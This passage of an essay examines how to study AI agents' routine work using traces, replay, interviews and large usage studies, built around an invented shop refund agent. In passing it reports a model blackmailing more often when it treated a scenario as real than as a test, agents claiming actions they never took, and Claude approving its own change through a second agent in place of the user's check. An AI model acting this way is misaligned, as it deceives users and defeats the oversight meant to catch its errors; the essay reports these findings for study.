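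In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the researchers say the cause is the server's changing load. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. A tiny rounding difference can change one token, which can change the rest of the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors also affect the output, especially for models that reason at length.

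Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and the model then gave the same answer every time. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one test took 42 seconds instead of 26, a slowdown of about 62 per cent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a later version with an average slowdown of 34 per cent. Only the company running the model can install such a fix, so the shop would depend on its provider. Because of the variation, the manager may be unable to reproduce the run she wants to explain, though she can still compare 100 runs with 100 others.

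The agent's environment has to be the same too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved copies of a simulated environment at 24 points, and each copy matched the original in automatic checks. But tools in the simulation failed at random, and the copies did not include the state of the random number generator that decided when. Reruns from the copies differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the failure rate was 5 per cent, and at 20 points when it was 20 per cent. The reruns all agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the reruns would have missed the problem. The test did not involve a model and the final scores were unaffected, so it is unclear how much such errors would change an agent's behaviour.

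Real systems are harder to restore than simulations. The payments database now shows that the shop has repaid the customer, so an agent that searched it today would find nothing to refund. The manager can feed the agent the recorded results instead, but only while the agent repeats its original actions. If it asks for approval when it didn't before, the trace contains no reply. A web agent in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) soon departed from its recorded run. After researchers removed one action from its options, its next choice matched the original run only about a quarter of the time, and it was often on a different page. Shah's method excludes real tools with side effects, and Canale and Soulis rely on a simulation that they can restore exactly.

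Providers also retire models. If the model the shop used is no longer available, the manager can give the old context window to its successor, but she will learn mainly about the successor. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't claim that their results for one model would apply to another. A company that keeps its own copy of an open-weight model avoids this problem.

Finally, a model may act differently if it treats the situation as a test. Lynch and colleagues (2025), who devised the blackmail scenario, reported that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs where its output stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where its output stated that it was being evaluated. They did not assign runs to these two groups at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. A replay that begins with a real context window probably contains fewer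 clues that it is a test than an invented scenario does, at least until the simulated tools start returning results.

### What an interview can add

Safety researchers usually do more than ask people why they did something. In the critical decision method, which Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor described in 1989, the interviewer takes an experienced worker through one difficult incident several times.

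1. The worker tells the story without interruption.
2. The two of them put the events on a timeline and mark the points where she made a decision or came to see the situation differently.
3. At each point, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she was trying to achieve, which other options she considered and why she rejected them.
4. The interviewer asks what she would have done if some detail had been different, and what a beginner might have missed.

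Questions about what the worker saw and when are easier to answer well than a bare "why?", but her answers still depend on her memory. Someone could give a model the agent's old trace and ask it the same questions, and the manager could then test some of its answers.

| Question | The clerk's answer | The agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you notice? | May include things that no system recorded, such as a colleague's warning | Can be checked against the context window, and tested by removing the item and rerunning |
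| What were you trying to achieve? | May reveal priorities that colleagues can confirm | Is a guess, which the manager can test by changing the instructions about speed or cost |
| What else did you consider? | May include options that she never acted on or mentioned | Can be compared with the reasoning text and with what the agent does in other reruns |
| What would have changed your decision? | Is a prediction that nobody can test on the same case | Is hardly needed, because the manager can make the change and count the results |

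Replay is clearly better for the last question. For the others, interviewing the clerk has a great advantage, because she can bring up something the interviewer hadn't thought of. Suppose she says that the person who approves refunds was on leave that week, and everyone knew that requests were going unanswered. The manager could rerun the agent thousands of times without discovering this, because it was never in the agent's input. Once the clerk has mentioned it, the manager can add the absence to the agent's context window and see whether the agent splits more refunds.

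## How should normal work be studied when agents do it?

A shop that keeps every trace of its agents' work can study the refunds that went well as easily as the ones that went wrong, which Safety-II researchers have rarely been able to do with human work. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about reliability, argues in *The normal work of creating reliability* (Surfing Complexity) that technology companies are not used to studying normal work. He knows of no reliability team that studies what happens when nothing seems to be happening. He suspects that interviews would be the best source, because programmers mostly work alone at a computer and an observer would have little to watch.

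When agents do the programming, researchers can read records of ordinary work in bulk. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 635,886 agent sessions from public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It includes sessions regardless of outcome, so researchers can compare successes with failures. Most of the logs contain the prompt, the reasoning text and every tool call with its result. But they often lack context, such as a project's custom instructions or the discussion that led to the request, and the model's name is missing for a quarter of the sessions.

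### What large studies of ordinary use have found

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The other came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic could follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end, but it could not reliably group customers' tool calls into runs, so it analysed each call separately. A model classified the records, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data.

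Claude Code typically ran for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But the longest runs were growing. One in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025, and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Among the customers' tool calls, 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible.

People also supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval about 20 per cent of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That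 is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and that new users approve each action partly because the default settings require it.

In the study, Anthropic could not detect when a person checked an agent's work later, outside the software it could observe. Conversely, the model that classified the records sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also could not tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, were real or simulated.

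A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A model judged whether each session had succeeded by checking the transcript for evidence such as passed tests or a user's confirmation. The researchers could not ask the users and did not know whether anyone went on to use the code. In sessions that produced code, managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, or may just be more likely to say when they have got what they wanted.

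Studies of the same product can also produce conflicting results. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse, with Claude Code asking in about 3 per cent of turns and users interrupting in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent. Its data came from open-source programmers who had chosen to publish their sessions, and the two teams may have counted questions differently. Neither result necessarily holds for coding agents in general.

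### A thousand refunds

None of these studies tried to explain how ordinary runs succeed. An invented example shows what such a study could find. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 refunds in a month. Before each one, it should search the payments database to confirm that the customer paid. The shop counts a refund as successful if the customer has the right sum within a week. By that standard, 980 succeed and 20 fail, so the monthly report gives a success rate of 98 per cent, the same as the month before.

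In 147 of the successful runs, or 15 per cent, the search took too long and returned nothing. The agent then found the payment in the shop's nightly copy of the database. It did the same in three of the failed runs.

| | Used the nightly copy | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund succeeded | 147 | 833 |
| Refund failed | 3 | 17 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 2% |

The monthly success rate doesn't reveal the workaround, because refunds failed equally often with and without it. An investigator who studied only the failures would find the nightly copy in three of the 20 failed runs, notice that the instructions don't allow it, and perhaps recommend a ban. But 147 refunds had succeeded that way, and a ban would delay or block similar ones.

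If the manager instead read 20 random traces of successful runs, she would have about a 96 per cent chance of seeing the workaround at least once. She could then write a short program to find the other cases. She might learn that nearly all of them occurred between nine and ten in the morning, that the agent usually tried the search twice before it used the copy, and that the first case was on 3 March. But if only 1 per cent of successful runs used the workaround, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 40 per cent chance of including one.

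The people who run the service would have to explain the rest. In March, the accounts department began running a large report every morning, which slows the database. The shop makes the nightly copy for its auditors, and the IT staff plan to stop making it in June. The copy has no records from after midnight, so the agent sometimes refunds a payment that a colleague has already cancelled. A clerk in accounts looks for these refunds every afternoon and stops them before any money leaves the shop.

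The 98 per cent success rate therefore depends partly on the clerk. If she went on leave, or the IT staff stopped making the copy, the rate could fall suddenly without any change in the agent.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) provides some evidence that outcome figures leave out a good deal. It studied three models on a test that simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Depending on the model and the setting, between 27 and 78 per cent of the runs that the test counted as successful involved a breach of procedure, such as telling the customer the wrong policy or claiming to have done something the agent had not. The range is rough because a language model judged the breaches and the test had flaws. The study also judged the agents against a written policy, which is work-as-prescribed. An invented confirmation is clearly bad, but a researcher studying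 normal work would want to know whether some of the other breaches were sensible adjustments to a poor policy.

### Adjustments that people make around agents

The clerk in accounts has adjusted her own work to fit the agent's, but she does not appear in the agent's traces. Some adjustments of this kind are logged because they take place in the chat. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts. The lessons a user draws from these exchanges are harder to find. She may word her next request differently, or warn a colleague never to give the agent two tasks at once, and the log will contain only the new wording.

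Even when behaviour is logged, counting it without reading the logs can mislead. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) collected the records behind 7,581 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) and examined 20 in detail. Those 20 showed that developers often gave the agent the same task several times to explore possible solutions, so the unused attempts would look like failures in a table of outcomes.

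People also repair an agent's work without telling it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which the agent had departed from what the user asked for or intended. They counted an episode only if the user objected or corrected the agent in the chat, so they missed cases where the user just discarded the result or rewrote the code by hand. They could see a resolution in only 9 per cent of the episodes. In many of the others, users may have fixed the problem themselves or given up.

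Baumann and colleagues could measure how much of the agents' code survived because their data included the code that programmers finally saved. Only 59.4 per cent did, mainly because people chose not to keep the rest. Much office work offers no such comparison. An employee may rewrite an agent's letter before sending it, and unless someone saves and compares the two versions, the company's records will make the agent's draft look successful.

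A logged approval can look the same whether a person reviewed the work carefully for half an hour or clicked "yes" from habit. Sometimes the approval does not come from a person at all. In the talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed, an incident manager at the company Chime, describes a user who told Claude to check with him before changing a phrase. Claude gave the job to a second agent, then told that agent the change looked perfect and could go ahead. Anyone who read only the second agent's trace might have thought the user had approved the change.

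*Conflict as Telemetry for Illegible AI* (LaPosta, 2026) proposes a way to find trouble around agents without watching everyone. It treats repeated escalations, reversals, requests for exceptions and rework as early signs that an organisation no longer understands how its agents make decisions. The paper is a short outline with no test results. The method should find adjustments that cause friction, but it would probably miss the repairs made by the clerk in accounts, which work so well that nobody complains.

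### Why one agent's trace is too narrow

David Woods is a leading researcher in resilience engineering, the study of how people and organisations keep complex systems working when something unexpected happens. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025), he argues that developers should design and test people and software agents as partners in a joint activity. In his view, the main difficulties in modern systems lie in coordination, so studying one agent at a time would miss many of them.

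He cites a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that one automated system could compensate for another's fault and so hide it from the crew until the aircraft was even harder to recover. The refund agent does something similar when it turns to the nightly copy. The refunds go through, and nobody learns that the database is getting slower. Rayo and colleagues also found that crews played a central part in resolving such problems by changing which automated systems were running and what each controlled.

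Something went wrong in all 18 events, and they involved aircraft systems, not language models. They are a reason to look for hidden compensation in ordinary agent work, but they don't show how common it is. Some of Woods's remedies are at an early stage. One is a diagram that helps people see what the software agents around them will do next. Woods says researchers have built examples for particular cases, but there are no tools yet for making these diagrams at scale.

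Reed is more concerned about what happens to the people. He draws on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that a more advanced automatic system may depend more on its human operators, even as they lose skills they no longer practise. In one incident Reed recounts, engineers asked an AI system to translate a feature into Go, a language they barely knew. The new code caused a second incident, and Reed estimates that it made the first one last two to three times as long. The engineer who wrote the original service had left long before.

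Reed's stories come from an informal exchange among people who analyse incidents, so they show what can happen but not how often. They do raise a problem with using interviews to fill the gaps in a trace, because fewer people may be able to explain a job as agents take over more of it. The shop should interview its refund clerks while they still remember handling refunds themselves.

### When the log becomes the plan

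A company that studies its traces will probably want to summarise them. The shop's manager might turn the month's 1,000 runs into a flowchart: search for the payment, use the nightly copy if the search fails, make the refund, write to the customer. The chart would be more accurate than most written procedures, so people might trust it. But it would omit the clerk in accounts, and by July, after the IT staff had stopped making the copy, it would also be wrong about the agent. If managers still used it to decide which runs were abnormal, they would be relying on a new version of work-as-imagined.

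A model that reads traces can introduce assumptions about how work should go. Tang and colleagues checked 100 of the episodes their model had identified and found that it sometimes reported a problem because the agent had departed from the model's standard of good behaviour, although the user had not objected. In other cases, it attributed a problem to the agent without having seen the relevant files. They added a second check, which discarded almost half of the 29,896 episodes the model had reported. If the shop's manager used a model to look for deviations without a similar check, the results might reflect the model's assumptions more than how her refunds were handled.

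Measures taken from logs can also become targets. One possible measure of the quality of an agent's code is the share that people keep. Baumann and colleagues found that people kept 65 per cent when the agent wrote virtually all the code in a session and 56 per cent when both contributed, but they warn that the higher figure may reflect either better code or less careful checking. The code from sessions where the agent wrote almost everything also introduced about three times as many potential security flaws per line. If a company rewarded teams for keeping more of the agent's code, they could most easily raise the figure by checking less of the code.

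The shop could make the same mistake by setting a target for fewer human corrections. The clerk in accounts already makes corrections without reporting them, and a target would give others a reason to do so too. Developers might also train agents on such measures. If a user's thanks counted as evidence of success, an agent could learn to ask for thanks.

### Leaving the write-up to a model

In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (Surfing Complexity, 2026), Hochstein objects to letting a model write the account of what the traces show. Writing forces an investigator to check whether her explanation fits the evidence, and nobody has to do that if a model writes the report. The report may describe connections between systems that don't exist, or omit ones that mattered, and still seem plausible to a reader who doesn't know the details. A programmer can test code that a model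 has written, but there is no comparable test for an incident report, so the organisation may never discover that it has learned something false.

He accepts that models can do much of the tedious data gathering, but objects to letting them write the explanation, especially as they will not talk to the people involved. Reed similarly says of summaries that "the AI is summarizing what it can see". He recalls incidents that happened because somebody had come back from holiday, which a model would be unlikely to work out from the records. He concedes that many reports by people in a hurry are just summaries too, and thinks an organisation that wants only summaries might as well not produce reports.

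Hochstein writes about software incidents generally, and his claim that a report cannot be tested is weaker for an agent's part in the work, because replay can test some explanations. If the explanation in a model's report is that slow searches led the agent to use the nightly copy, the manager can rerun the agent with a fast search and see whether it still uses the copy. She cannot test a statement about the clerk in accounts that way.

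Gathering evidence is also harder to separate from explaining it than Hochstein suggests. A model has to judge what matters to choose which passages to pass on, and METR's AI readers sometimes judged badly.

### A procedure for studying ordinary runs

A company that wants to learn from its agents' normal work could proceed as follows.

1. Take a random sample of successful runs, and read some of them in full.
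2. Find out how the runs differ from one another, and count how often each variation occurs.
3. Use replay to test what leads the agent to a particular variation.
4. Interview the people who give the agent work, check its output and run the systems it depends on.
5. Show extracts from the traces to experienced practitioners, and ask them to correct the interpretation.

Airlines already sample ordinary flights in cockpit audits, and *AgentLogs* shows that researchers can collect agents' runs whatever their outcome. The main danger is that some runs are never saved. Baumann and colleagues calculated that their average success score would fall from 73 out of 100 to 59 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned without being captured and deserved a zero. The company should therefore find out which runs its software fails to save before it draws a sample.

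Software can help find variation, but researchers have mostly used it to separate good runs from bad ones. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) combined the traces of an access-control agent into a diagram of its usual steps and grouped its final answers by similarity. Of 98 answers, 58 fell into one group and 37 into another, and a user then decided which group was desirable. The analysis treated the other three answers, each unlike the rest, as negligible. Someone who studies normal work should read those three first, because an unusual run may contain an adjustment that nobody has noticed.

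Researchers have tested replay in several experiments, though mainly with simulated tools or small models. Using it to explain why a company's successful runs differ is still a proposal. The company will probably need to use replay again after the interviews, to test what staff mentioned.

Researchers have long studied human work by interviewing people about difficult decisions. They have also interviewed the teams that build agents, as Pan and colleagues did, but the large studies of ordinary use have relied on transcripts. An obvious next step is to interview a clerk about a particular refund while looking at its trace together, though this is not yet an established method. She would need the kind of protection from punishment that airlines promise pilots, because an honest answer might reveal that she approves refunds without reading them or corrects them without permission.

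The best model for the review with practitioners comes from hospitals. In video-reflexive studies, researchers film ordinary work, choose short clips and watch them with the staff who appear in them. The staff explain what they were doing, often notice habits they had stopped seeing, and discuss what they might change. The surgical team in Amsterdam did something similar when it used black-box recordings in its debriefings. A trace is much harder to follow than a film, so the manager would have to choose a short extract, such as the ten lines around a slow search, and put it into plain language.

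The practitioners should probably see the extract before anyone's explanation of it, particularly a model's. Reed describes a study in which nurses performed 53 to 67 per cent better with an AI system's most accurate predictions, but 96 to 120 per cent worse with its most misleading ones. Clerks who have just read a confident but mistaken account of the nightly copy may be less likely to say what is wrong with it. If the clerks disagree about whether the agent should use the copy, the manager should record the disagreement, because they may have different ideas about what the payment check is for.
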